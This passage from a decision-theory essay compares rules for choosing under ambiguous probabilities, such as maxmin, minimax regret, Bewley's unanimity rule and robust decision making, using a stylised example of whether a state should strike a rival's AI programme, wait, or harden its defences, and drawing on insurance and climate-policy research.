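where *c*(*P*) is the cost of considering the probability assignment *P*. If the cost is zero inside a set of priors and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin. If the cost is relative entropy divided by θ, it is robust control. A lower cost means more aversion to uncertainty, because the opponent can consider bad probabilities more cheaply. Statisticians use the family too, as *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) does for estimates based on models that may be wrong.

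A government could also set its own penalty. Suppose it regards any *p* up to 0.25 as well supported, subtracts 0.6 points of loss for each percentage point above that, and rules out anything above 0.40. With *q* at 0.05, the opponent raises *p* to 0.40 if the government waits, because each extra percentage point adds a full point of loss, which is more than the penalty. The adjusted loss from waiting is 40 − 9 = 31. If the government strikes, the opponent stops at 0.25, because each further percentage point would add only half a point of loss, which is less than the penalty. The adjusted loss is 27.5 for a strike and 20 for hardening.

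The strike beats waiting here partly because the government has not allowed the opponent to raise *q*, even at a penalty. The family allows a penalty that covers both *p* and *q*, and a reviewer could ask officials to justify the two parts together. If high values of *p* carry a small penalty and high values of *q* a large one, the officials should be able to say what evidence supports the difference.

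## Minimising regret and requiring agreement among the probabilities

Averaging, maxmin and the smooth model all judge an option by its own losses. A government could instead ask how much worse each option might turn out to be than the best alternative, and choose the option for which the largest such gap is smallest. Savage suggested this rule in 1951. Economists call it *minimax regret*, and planners often call it "least worst regret".

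*Regret* here is a quantity, not a feeling. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, defines it as the gap between what an action achieves and what the best available action would have achieved if the true state were known. If each plausible prior counts as a possible state, the largest regret of an option *f* is

R(*f*) = max over *P* in *C* of [L_P(*f*) − min over *g* of L_P(*g*)]

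where L_P(*f*) is the expected loss from *f* under the prior *P*. The government picks the option with the smallest R, which Manski describes as the one uniformly nearest to optimal. The hindsight involved is about the odds. A government regrets a strike if it later learns that *p* was only 0.02, whatever the rival went on to do.

### Regret in the running example

Suppose first that *q* is known to be 0.05 and the only options are to wait or to strike. If *p* is 0.02, waiting loses 2 and a strike loses 16, so the regret from striking is 14. If *p* is 0.40, waiting loses 40 and a strike loses 35, so the regret from waiting is 5. The gap between the two options changes steadily with *p*, so the largest regrets are at the ends of the range. Minimax regret therefore favours waiting, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 14 for a strike. Maxmin favoured the strike, whose largest loss is 35,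 compared with 40 for waiting. It ignores the bottom of the range, where striking causes the larger regret.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best achievable result is the same in every state, because subtracting a constant does not change how the options rank. Here, with all three options available, the best achievable loss varies with *p*, from 2 at one end of the range to 29 at the other.

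| Option | Regret if *p* = 0.02 | Regret if *p* = 0.40 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Strike | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| Harden | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |

If *q* is ambiguous too, the case against a strike gets much stronger. Waiting looks worst when *p* is 0.40 and *q* is 0.02, where its regret against a strike is 8. A strike looks worst when *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.25, where its regret is 34. Hardening's largest regret is still only 4.2.

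When the only options are waiting and a strike, minimax regret gives the same answer as acting on the middle of each range, as would a Bayesian who thinks every value in the range equally likely. This makes it much less alarmist than maxmin, but it uses no more information. As with maxmin, a report that lowers only the best estimate of *p* doesn't change its answer, while one extreme opinion can. If 19 analysts put *p* at 0.15, a twentieth puts it at 0.80, and *q* is 0.05, the largest regrets are 25 for waiting and 7.5 for a strike, so minimax regret recommends the strike.

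### Why planners use it

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why minimax regret appeals to people who plan infrastructure. Suppose there are two scenarios. In a disaster, waiting loses 500 and a strike loses 499. In the other scenario, waiting loses 2 and a strike loses 16. Maxmin recommends the strike, because its worst loss is 499 rather than 500. Minimax regret recommends waiting, because waiting loses only 1 more than a strike in the disaster, while a strike loses 14 more than waiting in the other scenario.

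Public bodies also like procedures that need no probabilities, because their decisions can be worth a lot of money to particular firms and they want to avoid any suspicion of favouritism. Britain's National Grid has used least worst regret in its yearly decisions on which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. The rule also seems to do slightly better on average than worst-case planning. With two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between 0 and 1, Anderson and Zachary found an expected cost of 0.329 for minimax regret and 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

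Minimax regret does not always favour holding back. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used it to choose a climate policy across 100 versions of an economic model of the climate. It found the best policy for each version, averaging over that version's uncertain parameters, and then chose the candidate whose largest regret was smallest. This led to faster cuts in emissions, because acting late would have been the bigger mistake. In the running example, the bigger mistake is an unnecessary strike.

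A planner who avoids probabilities still has to make arbitrary choices. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly general conditions, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer when a planner has *n* quantities to set. A government deciding only how much to spend on hardening would therefore rely on at most two scenarios, however many its analysts had written. Whoever picked those scenarios would influence the decision about as much as someone picking a probability.

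### When an extra option changes the ranking

The better-known objection is that minimax regret can change its ranking of two options when a third appears. Suppose the government can again only wait or strike, with *q* at 0.05, and an official proposes a crash programme. The programme would protect the state completely from a breakthrough, with a loss of 25 whatever *p* is.

| Option | Regret if *p* = 0.02 | Regret if *p* = 0.40 | Largest regret |
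| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Strike | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Crash programme | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The rule rejects the crash programme but now recommends a strike, although nothing about the rival, the strike or waiting has changed. The proposal added 10 to the regret of both waiting and striking when *p* is 0.40. That raised the largest regret from waiting, but the largest regret from a strike stayed at 14 because it occurs at the other end of the range.

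Some of this is defensible. If complete protection was available for 25, a government that waited and met a breakthrough did miss more than it would have without that option. But a government that attacked missed the same chance, so it is hard to see why the crash programme should count in favour of attacking.

Minimax regret violates what decision theorists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Maxmin does not, and *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that it ranks options in the same order when others are added or removed. Anderson and Zachary show that any option that is the single best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitably designed alternative. They worry about firms manipulating a choice between projects this way, but an official who wanted a strike could also do it by proposing an extravagant plan that nobody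 would adopt. This would not work in the running example, because hardening has a lower expected loss than a strike at every plausible *p* and *q*, and therefore always has lower regret, whatever other options are available.

Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any continuous rule that depends only on regrets and never favours an option for having a larger regret must either violate independence or be equivalent to minimising expected cost for some assignment of probabilities. Measuring regret against the median option rather than the best makes manipulation harder but does not restore independence in general.

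Choices between pairs can also form a cycle. Suppose that in three scenarios plan X has losses of 0, 1 and 3, plan Y 1, 3 and 0, and plan Z 3, 0 and 1. When only two plans are available, the rule ranks Y above X, Z above Y, and X above Z. This can't happen in the running example, because the rule compares each pair of options at the middle of the ranges, but it could if the losses were less regular.

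Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, takes a more favourable view and uses failures of independence to identify ambiguity. On this approach, a person whose choice between two options depends on whether a third is available reveals that they are unsure of the odds. Stoye's axioms keep a weaker condition, under which adding an option that is not the best in any state cannot change the choice among the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also uses this condition. By this standard the crash programme is relevant, because it is the best of the three options when *p* is 0.40. A strike is irrelevant to the choice between waiting and hardening, because it is never the best.

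Minimising the largest regret has the awkward result that a government's decision can depend as much on how it groups its preparations as on how it estimates the threat. Suppose a ministry can protect the power grid, hospital networks or both. Each project costs 3 if the threat never comes and prevents a loss of 4 if it does. Assessed alone, each is worth doing, because the largest regret is 3 for doing it and 4 for leaving it out. Assessed together, the largest regrets are 8 for doing neither, 4 for doing one and 6 for doing both, so the ministry should fund only one. Anderson and Zachary, who constructed the numbers, found that worst-case planning gives the same answer.

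### Leaving the status quo only when every prior agrees

Both maxmin and minimax regret always produce an answer. The economist Truman Bewley thought that a person facing ambiguity might not have one. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped Savage's requirement that people can rank every pair of options, and added an assumption of *inertia*: there is a status quo, and a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to that status quo. A person prefers *f* to the status quo *g* only if

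L_P(*f*) < L_P(*g*) for every *P* in *C*

so a single plausible prior that favours *g* is enough to keep it. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) calls this the unanimity rule, because it works as though each prior belonged to an expert and the experts all had to agree.

If the government is currently waiting, neither hardening nor a strike passes the agreement test. When *p* is 0.02, waiting loses 2, hardening 6.2 and a strike at least 13. The government would start hardening only if evidence raised the bottom of the range for *p* above 0.125. It would strike only if the bottom of the range exceeded 0.70, because *q* might be 0.25, and if a strike also did better than hardening.

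Bewley's rule seems a sensible safeguard against war, but it blocks cheap precautions just as firmly. Suppose 19 analysts put *p* at 0.35 and one credible sceptic puts it at 0.02. At the average of about 0.33, hardening has an expected loss of 25 and waiting has one of 33, yet the sceptic can still veto the preparations under the rule.

The rule also gives little guidance when the priors disagree, beyond keeping to the status quo. One proposal applies unanimity wherever the priors agree and maxmin everywhere else. If *q* is 0.05 and the only options are waiting and a strike, the priors disagree about which is better. With the same set of priors, inertia then leaves the government waiting, while the maxmin completion recommends a strike.

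*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) proposes a stricter rule than Bewley's, under which one option beats another only if its worst expected result is better than the other's best. Under this rule, even hardening does not beat a strike, because hardening's worst expected loss is 29 and the strike's best is 13. The best-and-worst-case rule from Bardier and colleagues is looser than Bewley's and settles more comparisons. It ranks waiting above a strike when *q* is ambiguous, which Bewley's rule cannot do because a strike is better if *p* is 0.40 and *q* is 0.02. Bardier and colleagues describe the choice between such rules as a trade-off between conviction and decisiveness.

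### What counts as the status quo

*Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) defines the status quo as doing nothing or keeping one's current or previous decision. These can be very different. For example, a state already sabotaging a rival's training runs would have to change its current decision to stop.

Suppose such a state has already incurred the 10-point loss from a strike in the example, and that continuing carries the same chance of escalation and halves the chance of a breakthrough. Its expected loss is 100*q* + 50*p* if it continues and 100*p* if it stops and waits. If *p* is 0.40 and *q* is 0.02, continuing loses 22 and stopping loses 40. If *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.25, continuing loses 26 and stopping loses 2. Stopping is better under only one of the two priors, so under Bewley's rule the sabotage continues. The state doesn't switch to hardening either,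 because hardening loses 29 in the first case and 6.2 in the second, so it is also better than continuing only in the second.

A state with the same evidence and no campaign under way would not begin one, even if starting cost nothing. Bewley's rule therefore favours restraint only where restraint is already the policy. An agency that began a small operation without much discussion could afterwards insist that its critics prove, under every plausible prior, that ending it would be better. But if the campaign's payoff were another 10 points lower in the period under discussion, hardening would be better under every plausible prior, and a state already running the campaign would switch to hardening rather than simply stop.

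Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that people stuck with the status quo disproportionately in experiments, and that university staff did so when choosing health plans and retirement programmes. This is another reason to be wary of Bewley's rule. It gives a respectable reason for similar behaviour, so an official who is merely attached to an existing policy can easily appear to be following it. A government could instead adopt peace as its default, as Gilboa and colleagues discussed, whatever its current policy. That is probably the better default, but it needs a legal or moral argument about the use of force, which can't be derived from a set of probabilities.

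### Testing plans against many futures

Analysts at RAND developed a method that Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call *robust decision making* in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. It relies less on probabilities and more on testing plans. Analysts start with a proposed plan rather than a best estimate of the future. They run the plan through a model under a very large number of possible futures and mark those in which the result is unsatisfactory. Then they look for the conditions that the failures have in common, revise the plan to deal with them, and test it again. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes this as stress-testing, meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

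In the running example, the government has to say what result it could accept. Suppose it limits the expected loss to 25 and tests combinations of *p* and *q* spread evenly across the plausible ranges.

| Plan | Condition for staying within 25 | Share of combinations that meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | *p* is at most 0.25 | 61% |
| Strike | *p* is at most 0.30 − 2*q* | 16% |
| Harden | *p* is at most 0.33 | 82% |

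The conditions under which each option stays within the limit are more useful than the shares. A strike stays within it only if *p* is below about 0.26, and in nearly all of those cases waiting stays within it too. The strike therefore exceeds the limit in the futures that would be the reason for launching it. Hardening exceeds the limit only if *p* is above a third.

The next step is to fix that weakness. Suppose the government could spend 10 on preparations instead of 5 and cut the damage of a breakthrough to 35 instead of 60. The expected loss would be 10 + 35*p*, which is at most 24, so the revised plan passes at every probability considered. At the best estimate of *p*, its expected loss is 15.25, compared with 14 for the original, so the government would accept a slightly higher expected loss in exchange for more safety. It would then test the assumption that the extra spending reduces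 the damage. If the damage stayed at 60, the plan would fail whenever *p* exceeded 0.25, so the government would need to find out whether its preparations work.

Judging each plan against a fixed limit also avoids the problem with the crash programme, because a new proposal cannot change whether an old one passes. But the limit is a judgement that strongly affects the result. With a limit of 40, waiting passes everywhere, so the test gives no reason to act. The shares also depend on a judgement, because counting evenly spread combinations amounts to treating them as equally likely. Officials must still settle these choices, but they no longer have to agree on *p* first. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

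### Uses in AI policy

The fullest application to AI so far is another RAND study, *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025). Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of simulated futures, against a background of competition between the United States and China. The futures differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how strongly tasks depend on one another. Sytsma scored each package on growth, inequality, regret and the chance of reaching a stated goal.

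All the best packages strongly encouraged *vertical* automation, which improves processes that machines already perform, rather than *horizontal* automation, which replaces human labour. Many packages achieved moderate growth, but far fewer achieved enough to reshape global economic leadership, and only under particular technological conditions. A policy that is robust for a modest goal may therefore not be robust for an ambitious one. Similarly, in the running example, the loss limit decides which plans pass.

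Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, come closer to the question of a rival's breakthrough. They wrote scenarios for four kinds of crisis: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. They chose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, by combining features such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then rated the capabilities a government would need in each scenario and ranked them under several decision rules.

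Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployed systems in 32 percent. If the general pattern holds, a government could begin preparing before its officials agree on how cautious to be. But the evidence is thin, because the team relied on its own ratings, which covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. The team also acknowledges that leaving the scenarios unweighted makes the choice of scenarios an implicit weighting.

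Their "no-regret" rule differs from minimax regret. It picks capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) similarly offers 23 "low-regret" recommendations. Hardening's largest regret in the running example is low but not zero, because it costs 4.2 more than waiting if *p* is 0.02. Its advocates, including Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, still have to argue that it is worth the cost.

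Governments are also producing scenarios that could support this kind of test. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, combines six critical uncertainties into five futures. It leaves out any British policy response so that officials can test policies against them. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a simpler exercise, in which the advocate of a policy tries to write one plausible scenario where it makes the world better. One scenario can't show that a policy is robust, but writing it can expose missing steps, since an advocate of a strike, for example, would have to describe what the rival did the next day.

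## Lowering the chance of a breakthrough versus lowering its damage

A government that has settled on a rule for deciding under ambiguity still has to choose between making a breakthrough less likely and making it less harmful. Insurance economists have studied this choice under ambiguity, and their theorems are the closest general results on whether unclear odds favour prevention.

In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished *self-protection*, which is spending that lowers the chance of a loss, from *self-insurance*, which is spending that lowers its size. Someone may exercise to make a heart attack less likely, which is self-protection, or to make one less severe, which is self-insurance. Attacking a rival's AI programme is self-protection, and hardening against a breakthrough is self-insurance.

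### Why pessimism can discourage prevention

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, use the smooth ambiguity model to show that ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance but can lower self-protection. Their proof treats an ambiguity-averse person as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with gloomier beliefs. If model *i* has weight *w_i*, puts the chance of a loss at *p_i* and gives expected utility *U_i*, the person acts on the distorted probability

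p̂ = Σ *w_i* φ′(*U_i*) *p_i* / Σ *w_i* φ′(*U_i*)

Because φ is concave, its slope φ′ is steepest for the models with the worst prospects. Those models have the highest chance of a loss, so p̂ is above the plain average.

Suppose there are only two outcomes, good and bad, and let *u*′ be the value of a little extra money in each. For one more unit of money in the bad outcome, the person would pay up to

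p̂*u*′(bad) / [p̂*u*′(bad) + (1 − p̂)*u*′(good)]

which rises with p̂. For a small cut in the chance of the bad outcome, they would pay, per unit of probability, up to

[*u*(good) − *u*(bad)] / [p̂*u*′(bad) + (1 − p̂)*u*′(good)]

The numerator is the benefit. It doesn't depend on p̂, because the spending lowers the chance of a breakthrough by the same amount under every model. The denominator is the felt cost of paying. The person pays whichever outcome occurs, but the payment hurts more in the bad one, when they have less money. A higher p̂ makes the bad outcome seem more likely, so the felt cost rises and the person will pay less for prevention.

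For example, suppose a state has 100 units of resources, which a breakthrough would cut to 40, and that it values resources logarithmically. If ambiguity aversion raises the probability it acts on from 0.15 to 0.38, the state would give up 0.61 units instead of 0.31 to have one more unit after a breakthrough. It would give up only 0.58 units instead of 0.75 to lower the chance of a breakthrough by one percentage point.

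A strike could easily do this kind of harm. If it drove away the state's allies and the rival succeeded anyway, the state would face the breakthrough without them. A more pessimistic government considers this outcome more likely.

The theorems assume that the ambiguity concerns only the chance of the bad outcome, so the odds among the other outcomes are known. For self-insurance, the bad outcome must still be the worse one after the spending. The self-protection result also requires that people become less averse to a given risk as they get richer, and that the spending does not bring the models' estimates closer together. If the spending pushes the estimates further apart, the case for self-protection is even weaker.

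Experimental results are consistent with this. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015), people were more likely to buy insurance when the probability of a loss rose by an ambiguous amount. When they could not buy insurance, they spent more on precaution if they knew the probability than if it was ambiguous.

### What separates the theorems

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that ambiguity aversion raises both kinds of spending. The two results are consistent because they make different assumptions about prevention. In Snow's model, spending cuts every estimate of the chance of a loss by the same proportion. A measure that halves the chance takes 20 percentage points off an estimate of 0.40 and only one point off an estimate of 0.02, so it helps most under the highest estimate and brings the estimates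 closer together. In the cases where Alary and colleagues find that self-protection falls, the measure takes the same number of points off every estimate, which leaves them as far apart as before.

The felt cost of prevention rises in Snow's model too, but the benefit rises by more. Alary and colleagues sketch the reason. An ambiguity-neutral person spends up to the point where the average benefit of a little more spending equals its average cost. Part of that cost is the same whatever the chance of a loss, and the rest grows with the chance, as the benefit does. Because the benefit covers both parts, it is larger than the part of the cost that grows. The extra spending is therefore worth more under models with a higher chance of loss, which an ambiguity-averse person weights more heavily.

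Timing also matters. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, assumes that people pay for prevention in one period and face the possible loss in the next, as when someone exercises in youth to avoid a heart attack in old age. Pessimism about the second period then has no effect on how much the payment hurts in the first. Prevention depends instead on *ambiguity prudence*, a tendency to set more aside when the future becomes more ambiguous. People have it if their aversion to ambiguity does not grow as their prospects improve. The exponential φ in the robust-control formula is the borderline case, in which the aversion stays constant.

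| What prevention does to the models' estimates | Self-protection if the cost falls alongside the loss | Self-protection if the cost comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brings them closer together | Rises if every estimate falls by the same proportion, otherwise unclear | Rises, given ambiguity prudence |
| Leaves them as far apart | Falls | Unchanged if φ is exponential, rises if ambiguity aversion declines as prospects improve |
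| Pushes them further apart | Falls | Falls if φ is exponential, otherwise unclear |

Berger considers the last row the least plausible and thinks prevention usually reduces ambiguity. That seems right for exercise that prevents heart attacks, but it is much less obvious for a preventive attack on another state.

### A strike and hardening compared

In the running example a strike halves *p*, whatever *p* is, so it resembles the prevention in Snow's model. Across the plausible range of *p*, the expected loss varies by 38 if the state waits, by about 23 if it hardens and by 19 if it strikes. If the state knows *q*, both actions reduce its exposure to doubt about the rival's technology, the strike slightly more. Each action's cost, 5 or 10, hurts the same amount whether or not a breakthrough follows, so pessimism does not make it feel larger.

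The advantage would disappear if the strike only closed off a minor route to a breakthrough and took two percentage points off every estimate. The expected loss would be 13 + 100*p*, which varies by 38, as much as the expected loss from waiting. Because the strike's expected loss would be 13 higher at every value of *p*, no degree of ambiguity aversion could justify it. An advocate of a strike therefore has to argue that it would do the most good if the rival were close to success. That may be true if the rival depends on one large datacentre, but it may be false if the rival is close because it already has the key algorithm and has copied it to several sites.

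How well hardening works matters more under ambiguity than at the best estimates. At the best estimates, hardening beats a strike even if it achieves nothing, with an expected loss of 20 against 22.5. In the worst case with *q* known, the loss is 35 for a strike and 40 for waiting. If hardening cuts the damage of a breakthrough to *D*, its loss is 5 + 0.4*D*, so it beats a strike only if *D* is below 75 and beats waiting only if *D* is below 87.5. The example assumes that *D* is 60.

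A state could also do both, for an expected loss of 15 + 100*q* + 30*p*. Each measure leaves less for the other to prevent, so with *q* at 0.05, adding a strike to hardening lowers the expected loss only if *p* exceeds 0.50, whereas a strike alone beats waiting once *p* exceeds 0.30. A government that hardens first therefore needs a much stronger case for attacking. New evidence can still lead to more of both kinds of action. *Climate policy*, which models a planner who weighs best and worst cases, finds that new information may lead the planner both to cut emissions more and to adapt more to warming.

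### The ambiguity that a strike creates

All of this assumes that the state knows *q*. If *q* could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.25, uncertainty about escalation widens the range of the strike's expected loss by 23 points. The loss then runs from 13 to 55, a range of 42, compared with 38 for waiting. The theorem on self-protection also no longer applies directly, because escalation is a separate bad outcome with unknown odds.

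The full range gives a lot of weight to the extreme combinations. With the two models of *p* and the two models of *q* from the smooth-model calculation, the variance of the expected loss is 325 for waiting and 141 for a strike. Mild ambiguity aversion therefore still reduces waiting's initial 7.5-point advantage. But that advantage never falls below about 1.8 points, and it grows again as aversion increases and the worst combination gets more weight.

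The effect of the strike on *p* may be ambiguous too, because the rival might respond by rebuilding quickly or by moving its programme to hidden sites, where outsiders could no longer estimate its progress. Either response would put the strike in the row of the table that Berger considers least plausible.

Hardening can fail in the same way. If preparations might cut the damage to 60 or might not cut it at all, the expected loss from hardening runs from 6.2 to 45, about as wide a range as for waiting. But preparations that fail leave the state only 5 points worse off than if it had waited. A strike that fails to slow the rival leaves the state 15 points worse off at the best estimate of *q*, and 35 points worse off if *q* is 0.25.

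Doctors deciding whether to treat a patient may be similarly unsure whether the patient is ill or whether the treatment will work. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, found that ambiguity about the diagnosis makes an ambiguity-averse doctor more inclined to treat, while ambiguity about the treatment's effects makes the doctor less inclined to. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) explains both results by the spread of expected utilities. If the patient may or may not be ill, treatment reduces the difference between the two cases. If the patient is certainly ill but the treatment may fail, not treating has a known result and treating does not. Both effects are stronger when the possible probabilities are further apart around the same average.

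This closely parallels the choice between striking and waiting, because both decisions are yes or no rather than about how much to spend. The state is unsure whether the rival will succeed, like a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis, and also unsure what an attack would do, like a doctor with an untried drug. The medical results favour a strike because of the first doubt but weigh against it because of the second, so the choice depends on which doubt is larger and how much is at stake in each.

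Some financial research seems to favour holding back more generally. *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Flammer, Giroux and colleagues, 2025) shows that ambiguity deters investment more than an equivalent risk does. People reject some investments with ambiguous odds that they would accept with known odds, and never the reverse. This result would apply to a strike if striking were the only option with unknown odds. But waiting also has unknown odds, so a state cannot avoid ambiguity by declining to strike.

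*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* cites Fleurbaey's argument that ambiguity aversion has no place in public decisions, such as whether to approve a treatment, even if individual doctors feel it. A government that accepted this argument would act on its average estimates instead.

### What the climate studies found

Economists have applied these ideas most fully to climate policy. Cutting emissions (*abatement*) costs money now and reduces harm later, and scientists' models give different estimates of how much harm there will be.

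Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, show that ambiguity aversion raises abatement if the models with the worst prospects are also the ones in which a little more abatement helps most. In their simplest example, one model holds that emissions do not affect the climate, and the other holds that they do and that abatement makes severe damage less likely. Abatement helps only under the second model, so it narrows the gap between the two models' prospects, and an ambiguity-averse planner does more of it.

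The three then used DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They gave equal weight to 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. They compared two fixed plans with business as usual, rather than looking for the best policy, and measured the gain as a percentage of steady consumption.

Millner and colleagues estimated that holding carbon dioxide to 560 parts per million, twice the pre-industrial level, was worth 0.63 percent of consumption to a planner with no ambiguity aversion. At an ambiguity aversion of 50, five times the value they treat as representative, it was worth 0.76 percent. The same increase in ambiguity aversion raised the value of a stricter limit, 420 parts per million, from about 0.09 to 0.25 percent. These effects are small, and they depend heavily on the damage the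 model assumes. In the standard DICE model, warming of 5°C reduces world output by 6.5 percent. When Millner and colleagues instead used a damage function from Weitzman, which puts that loss at 25 percent, the 560 limit was worth more than 20 percent of consumption and ambiguity aversion made a large difference.

Economists have also studied abrupt changes in the climate, which are more like an AI breakthrough. In *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) identify two ways ambiguity aversion affects the best policy: through the policy's effect on the probability of crossing a tipping point, and through the change in the policy's value once the climate has crossed it. In their numerical model, ambiguity aversion raised the best carbon tax only slightly.

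Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni used real disagreement among experts in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*. In an earlier study, Zickfeld and co-authors asked 12 leading climate scientists how likely global warming was to cause a major Atlantic current to collapse. Three saw no chance of a collapse at any temperature, and one did not answer. Of the other eight, four put the chance at 5 percent or more for 2°C of warming, and two put it at 90 percent for 6°C. The experts disagreed much less at lower temperatures, so abatement brought their estimates closer together.

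Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni separated this effect from ambiguity prudence by inventing a second set of experts whose estimates stayed equally far apart at every temperature. Almost all of the extra abatement came from the convergence of the original experts' estimates. Prudence alone made a visible difference only at very high levels of aversion. In the standard functions they used, a planner whose risk aversion is above 1 is not ambiguity-prudent.

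They then added the possible collapse to DICE as a permanent loss of 20 percent of output, starting in 2100. The planner in their model is averse to ambiguity only if its aversion to model uncertainty exceeds its aversion to risk.

| Planner | Extra cut in emissions, 2010 to 2100 | Carbon price in 2015, per tonne of CO₂ | Warming by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard DICE, no collapse | none | $17.7 | 3.1°C |
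| Collapse possible, neutral to risk and ambiguity | 13.4% | $20.4 | 2.91°C |
| Risk aversion 1, no ambiguity aversion | 15.3% | $20.8 | 2.89°C |
| Risk aversion 1, model uncertainty aversion 10 | 18.8% | $21.5 | 2.84°C |
| Risk aversion 10, no ambiguity aversion | 42.4% | $27.0 | 2.50°C |

The possibility of a collapse accounts for most of the change in the first four rows. The planner who cuts emissions most is very averse to risk and not at all averse to ambiguity. With risk aversion at 4, raising model uncertainty aversion from 0 to 10 cut emissions by a further 8 percent. This effect depended heavily on the size of the disaster. It was 1.3 percent when the collapse reduced output by 10 percent and nearly 20 percent when the collapse reduced output by 30 percent.

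Ambiguity about the remedy has the opposite effect. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a model by Peixin Liu and co-authors in which the best policy without ambiguity cuts emissions by 51.5 percent. Aversion to ambiguity raises the cut to 56.9 percent when the ambiguity is about climate sensitivity and to 54.1 percent when it is about economic damage, but lowers it to 48.8 percent when it is about the cost-effectiveness of abatement. Two sources of ambiguity with opposite effects offset each other. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, also ask when and why greater concern about uncertainty leads to more proactive policy.

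### Where a rival state differs from the climate

Most of these studies find that ambiguity aversion raises abatement, but that finding does not by itself support early action against a rival. Abatement brings estimates of the danger together partly because experts agree that a world close to today's temperature is fairly safe. An attack on a rival's programme does not lead to a condition that all analysts consider safe, because the rival keeps its researchers and its knowledge. Analysts might disagree more about the rival's progress after the attack than they did before.

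Unlike a strike, abatement also carries no risk of retaliation. In Liu's model, abatement adds doubt about its cost-effectiveness, which lowers the best level of abatement by less than three percentage points. A strike adds doubt about war, and in the running example that doubt reverses the choice between striking and waiting under maxmin.

Planners can also adjust abatement, cutting emissions a little more or a little less, and most of the theorems concern small changes in effort. Sabotage comes in degrees, but bombing a datacentre is a large step, and a government cannot undo an attack if the rival reacts badly.

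The analogy fits less aggressive kinds of prevention better. Suppose a limit on chip exports costs the state 4 and cuts the chance of a breakthrough by a fifth, without any risk of escalation. The expected loss is then 4 + 80*p*, which is 16 at the best estimate, slightly worse than waiting. In the worst case it is 36, compared with 40 for waiting, so a sufficiently ambiguity-averse government would choose the limit over waiting. This result assumes that the rival would not respond dangerously. That assumption is easier to defend for export limits than for an attack, though the rival could still retaliate through trade.

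The climate studies also leave out much of the choice between prevention and hardening. Berger and colleagues excluded adaptation from their main model because they saw little scope for it to reduce catastrophic losses, though they note that including it would strengthen their results. A government that expected a breakthrough to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage might likewise see little scope for hardening to reduce its losses. If it used maxmin, it would then have to choose between striking and waiting, and its choice would again depend on whether it allowed for any doubt about *q*.

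## Waiting for better evidence

The comparisons so far assume that the state decides once, on today's evidence. In practice, a state can often wait a few months, learn more, and strike then if the news is bad. This option makes waiting more attractive than the tables above suggest.

A state that waits can still attack later, but it can't undo an attack. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. The idea goes back to work in 1974 by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately by Claude Henry. According to the summary in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), even a society with no aversion to risk should lean towards flexible decisions if it expects to learn more.

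### What learning is worth

Suppose the state can find out *p* exactly and then strike on the same terms as today. It knows that *q* is 0.05, and it can only wait or strike. As in the smooth-model example, it starts with two models, one with *p* at 0.02 and a weight of 25/38, the other with *p* at 0.40 and a weight of 13/38. If it learns that *p* is 0.02, it waits and loses 2. If it learns that *p* is 0.40, it strikes and loses 35.

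| Plan | Plain average | Smooth model, θ = 0.1 | Maxmin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strike now | 22.5 | 26.8 | 35 |
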